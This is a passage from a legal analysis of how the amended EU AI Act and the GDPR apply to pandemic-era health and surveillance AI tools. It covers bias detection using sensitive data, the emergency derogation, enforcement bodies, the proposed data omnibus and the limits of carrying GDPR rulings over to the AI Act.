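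### Using sensitive data to look for bias

One change that already applies, Article 4a, allows organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Suppose a model flagged 80 of 100 native-born patients who later became seriously ill, but only 50 of 100 immigrants who did. The hospital can discover this difference only by combining health records with information about patients' origins, much of which is sensitive.

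The original AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. It works as the kind of law that Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires and that the Belgian airports lacked. Several conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and protects the data with up-to-date measures, such as pseudonymisation.
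- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the sensitive data.
- The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their storage period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

Under the ban on sharing, a hospital that finds its bought-in model is missing immigrants can tell the vendor the error rates, but it cannot use Article 4a to send the patient records that would help the vendor find the cause. The ban protects patients from having their files shared in the name of fairness, but it may also slow repairs.

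National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly circumscribed. The adopted article uses the words "strictly necessary". The article does not permit an organisation to train or run a model on sensitive data for any other purpose. The Friuli authorities could have used it to check their ranking for bias, but they would still have needed another law for the ranking itself.

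### The emergency derogation

Under Article 46 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products covered by the Act, may permit the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. It may do this only for exceptional reasons, which include protecting people's life and health. The permission covers one country and lasts for a limited time while the provider finishes the assessment. Other member states and the Commission have 15 calendar days to object.

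This derogation would help less in a pandemic than it seems to, because the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy. The derogation shortens the procedure, but the requirements still apply. A developer that had built an app in eleven days, as Lithuania's did, would be unlikely to have the test results to convince the authority.

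The derogation would help a patient-risk tool even less. Providers of systems listed in point 5 of Annex III normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a provider that asked for the derogation would have to satisfy an authority it could otherwise have left out. The derogation is more useful for face recognition, which may need a check by an outside body.

If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, law-enforcement and civil-protection authorities can start using a system without prior permission and ask for it during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. Article 46 does not give hospitals or health ministries this power. It also does not apply to medical devices, because the law on medical devices has its own emergency derogation.

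Article 46 does not suspend the GDPR, so a public authority could get permission within days for a ranking that still lacked a legal basis under the GDPR. The deployer would also still have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, although it might not have to submit the results.

### Who enforces the AI Act

Each country chooses its market surveillance authorities. For medical devices, the authority is normally the body that already supervises them. For face recognition used by police, border guards or courts, the Act requires a data-protection authority or another body with the same independence. The EDPS enforces the AI Act within the EU's own institutions. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office usually has sole responsibility for supervising that system, but national authorities still supervise a hospital that uses it.

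The regulator that knows the pandemic cases best may therefore not have a leading role. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority and left the Garante with its existing powers. If a health authority in Friuli deployed a high-risk ranking tool, two or three regulators could examine it.

Countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and some were late. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union still cited the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. Their regulation does not specify which countries were late or how many.

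Article 77 also gives access to information about AI systems to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. Under the original Act, these bodies could demand documentation about Annex III systems directly. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which must pass on what it has and, where necessary, obtain the rest from the provider or deployer without undue delay. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were breached, the rights bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

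Having to go through the market surveillance authority could slow an equality body down, particularly in a country that set up that authority late. Data-protection authorities are less affected because they keep their GDPR powers to demand information from a controller. They also gain the kind of documents that the Czech authority lacked in 2020, since a provider's technical file should record how it trained and tested a model.

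Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. As under the GDPR, each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies.

### The data omnibus proposal

The GDPR may change before the high-risk duties apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed separate amendments, known as the data omnibus, to make data easier to use and to remove overlaps between laws. The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament will then negotiate, so the present GDPR still applies.

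The Commission wanted to rewrite the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data could more often fall outside the GDPR. The Council would keep the definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, with technical and legal guidance from the EDPB so that authorities apply them consistently. The practical difference for tracing data may be small, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that pseudonymised data can be non-personal for some recipients.

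The Council would also let companies rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, even if the data are not pseudonymised, though people could object to their data being used. The case for this is that developers use data about too many people to ask each one for consent, and that a single rule would prevent national authorities from giving different answers, as they did on the legal basis for tracing apps.

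noyb's *KI*, published a month before the Council's vote, attacks a leaked draft as the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The privacy group argues that companies could use anything they had ever obtained about a person, including someone who was never their customer, without weighing that person's interests in each case. Unions and consumer groups have also opposed the wider package. The October position answers part of this criticism, because it keeps Article 6 of the GDPR as the legal basis and includes a right to object, though Rudl considers that basis shaky.

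The right to object protects people only if they can use it, and some may have no chance to do so in time, like the travellers in the Paris mask-detection trial. Someone whose old posts are in a training set may never find out, and a company cannot easily remove the influence of one person's posts from a finished model.

The legitimate-interests rule would do little for public-health tools. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so the rule would not have helped the Friuli health authorities. Health data would still need an Article 9 exception, and the Commission's proposal would add two. One would cover sensitive data that remain in an AI system's training data despite efforts to keep them out. The other would allow biometric verification if the person alone controls the biometric data or the means of checking them. A quarantine app that kept the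 face template on the user's phone might qualify, but Linate airport's central archive would not. Article 9 stays as it is unless Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

### How far the GDPR decisions carry over

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from the rule on bias and one on data used in regulatory sandboxes. A data-protection authority can therefore apply the reasoning in pandemic decisions such as Friuli and Karantinas directly to a new AI tool, whatever the AI Act requires. It is unclear whether a market surveillance authority should also follow those decisions when it applies the AI Act.

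The AI Act takes its definitions of personal data, sensitive data and profiling from the GDPR, so court rulings on those terms should count under both laws. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If a fault in a patient-risk tool exposed health records, the hospital might therefore have to report it both as a data breach under the GDPR and as a serious incident under the AI Act.

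The case against is that product-safety law covers whether a product is safe enough for its intended purpose, and Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that better design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A data-protection authority can also consider whether a public body should be using such a tool on people at all. An accurate, well-documented patient ranking could meet every requirement in the AI Act and still be unlawful for the reason the Garante gave, that no law allowed it. The AI Act doesn't require a legal basis, so the market surveillance authority would have no reason to follow the Garante on that point.

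The same difference affects proportionality. Norway's authority weighed Smittestopp's benefit against its intrusion in a month with few infections. Under the AI Act, legislators did most of that weighing in advance, when they decided which uses to list in Annex III, so a high-risk tool does not lose its approval just because an epidemic has faded.

Responsibility under the GDPR carries over only partly to the AI Act. Under the Karantinas judgment, a controller is whoever influenced the processing for its own purposes, whereas a provider under the AI Act is whoever supplies the system under its own name or trademark. If an agency shaped a tool but let a developer release it under the developer's name, the agency might be a controller under the GDPR but only a deployer under the AI Act, or neither provider nor deployer if it never used the tool. Guild reads the judgment as a ruling on responsibility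 for AI tools, which is therefore sound for the GDPR but unreliable for the AI Act.

It is hardest to tell whether the GDPR rule that fines require intent or negligence carries over to the AI Act. The AI Act lists intent and negligence among the factors that affect a fine, as the GDPR does. But it has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 83(3), on which the Court of Justice partly based the rule, and it tells member states to write their own rules on penalties. A country could argue that these differences leave it free to fine a provider that was not at fault. The provider would reply that the Court found nothing in the GDPR's very similar list of factors to suggest liability without fault. A court will probably have to decide once authorities impose the first fines.
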